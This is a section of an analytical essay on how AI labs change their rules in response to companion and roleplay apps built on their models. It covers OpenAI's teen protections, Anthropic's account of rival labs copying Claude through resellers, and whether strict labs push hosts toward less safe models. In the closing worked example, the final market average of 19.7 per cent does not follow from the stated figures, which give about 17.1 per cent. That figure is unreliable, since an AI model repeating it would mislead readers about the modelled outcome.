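Labs have acted against individual hosts more visibly than they have changed their general rules in response to hosts. OpenAI demanded a filter from AI Dungeon and suspended FoloToy, but its rules already banned sexualising children.

OpenAI's ready-made policies for protecting teenagers are a possible exception. The company published them for developers in March 2026, four months after PIRG's report on the Kumma bear. The toy scandals may have contributed, but lawsuits over ChatGPT gave OpenAI another strong reason to protect teenagers. It is also unclear whether chatbots posing as therapists on companion apps prompted OpenAI's newer rule against claiming professional credentials.

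Misuse through resellers provides better evidence, because in one case a lab named the misuse and described what it had changed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It said that such labs got around its restrictions through services that resell access to Claude. Anthropic then tightened identity checks on the account types that fraudsters had used most, such as those for startups and security researchers. However, it was protecting its own technology and, in its view, national security, rather than a host's users.

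Harm linked to the labs' own chatbots has led to bigger changes. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced parental controls within days and introduced them in September.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that this version has tighter limits on self-harm and sexual content and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. A company can think teenagers need more protection without believing that its adult product is harmful, so Elgan goes too far in calling the launch an admission that OpenAI knowingly sells adults a harmful product because it is profitable. But the launch does show that OpenAI can turn off some forms of simulated affection. Hosts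 don't get these protections automatically, so a companion app that rents an OpenAI model still has to build its own.

### Do strict labs push users away or set a standard?

If strict labs turn away roleplay hosts, those hosts may end up using models that behave worse. Players left AI Dungeon for NovelAI, and roleplay on OpenRouter shifted towards open-weight models in 2025, both of which fit this account. But lower prices may have caused much of the OpenRouter shift, and the new models weren't necessarily less safe.

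In Liao, Li and colleagues' companion test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed 22.2 per cent of the time on average. Switching from it to the open-weight GLM 5.3 Flash would cut a host's failure rate by nearly two-thirds, while switching to Qwen3-32B would nearly double it. The risk from strict rules therefore depends heavily on which model a departing host chooses.

When one lab adopts a strict safety policy, others sometimes copy it. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also pressing for such policies, so Anthropic's example was only part of the reason.

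The labs agree less about companions, and their rules on erotic chatbots still differ. When one lab loosens its policy, the others don't automatically follow. Days after Altman announced the plan for erotica, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said Microsoft would not offer such a service.

Restrictions on teenagers have spread among some large companies. In January 2026, about three months after Character.AI announced its ban, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta faced its own legal action over child safety, so it may have decided independently. But small hosts such as HereHaven saw Character.AI's ban as a chance to win its users. A large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect has more reason to copy a strict rule than a solo developer who is still looking for customers.

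Competition could also lead strict labs to relax their rules. OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another lab releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The clause has conditions attached and doesn't concern companions, but under it a rival's conduct could change which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient.

Researchers could test both claims by measuring the failure rates of the models that roleplay hosts use most and weighting each rate by the model's share of roleplay traffic. They would repeat the measurement for a year or so after a lab tightened its rules, to give users and other labs time to respond.

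Suppose a lab with 30 per cent of the traffic has a failure rate of 8 per cent, and all other labs have a rate of 25 per cent. The market average is 19.9 per cent. If stricter rules drive two-thirds of the lab's traffic to its rivals, the average rises to 23.3 per cent. But if the rivals follow its example and cut their failure rate to 21 per cent, the average falls to 19.7 per cent. A strict lab could therefore lose most of its roleplay hosts and still make the market slightly safer, if its rivals copied a modest part of its approach.
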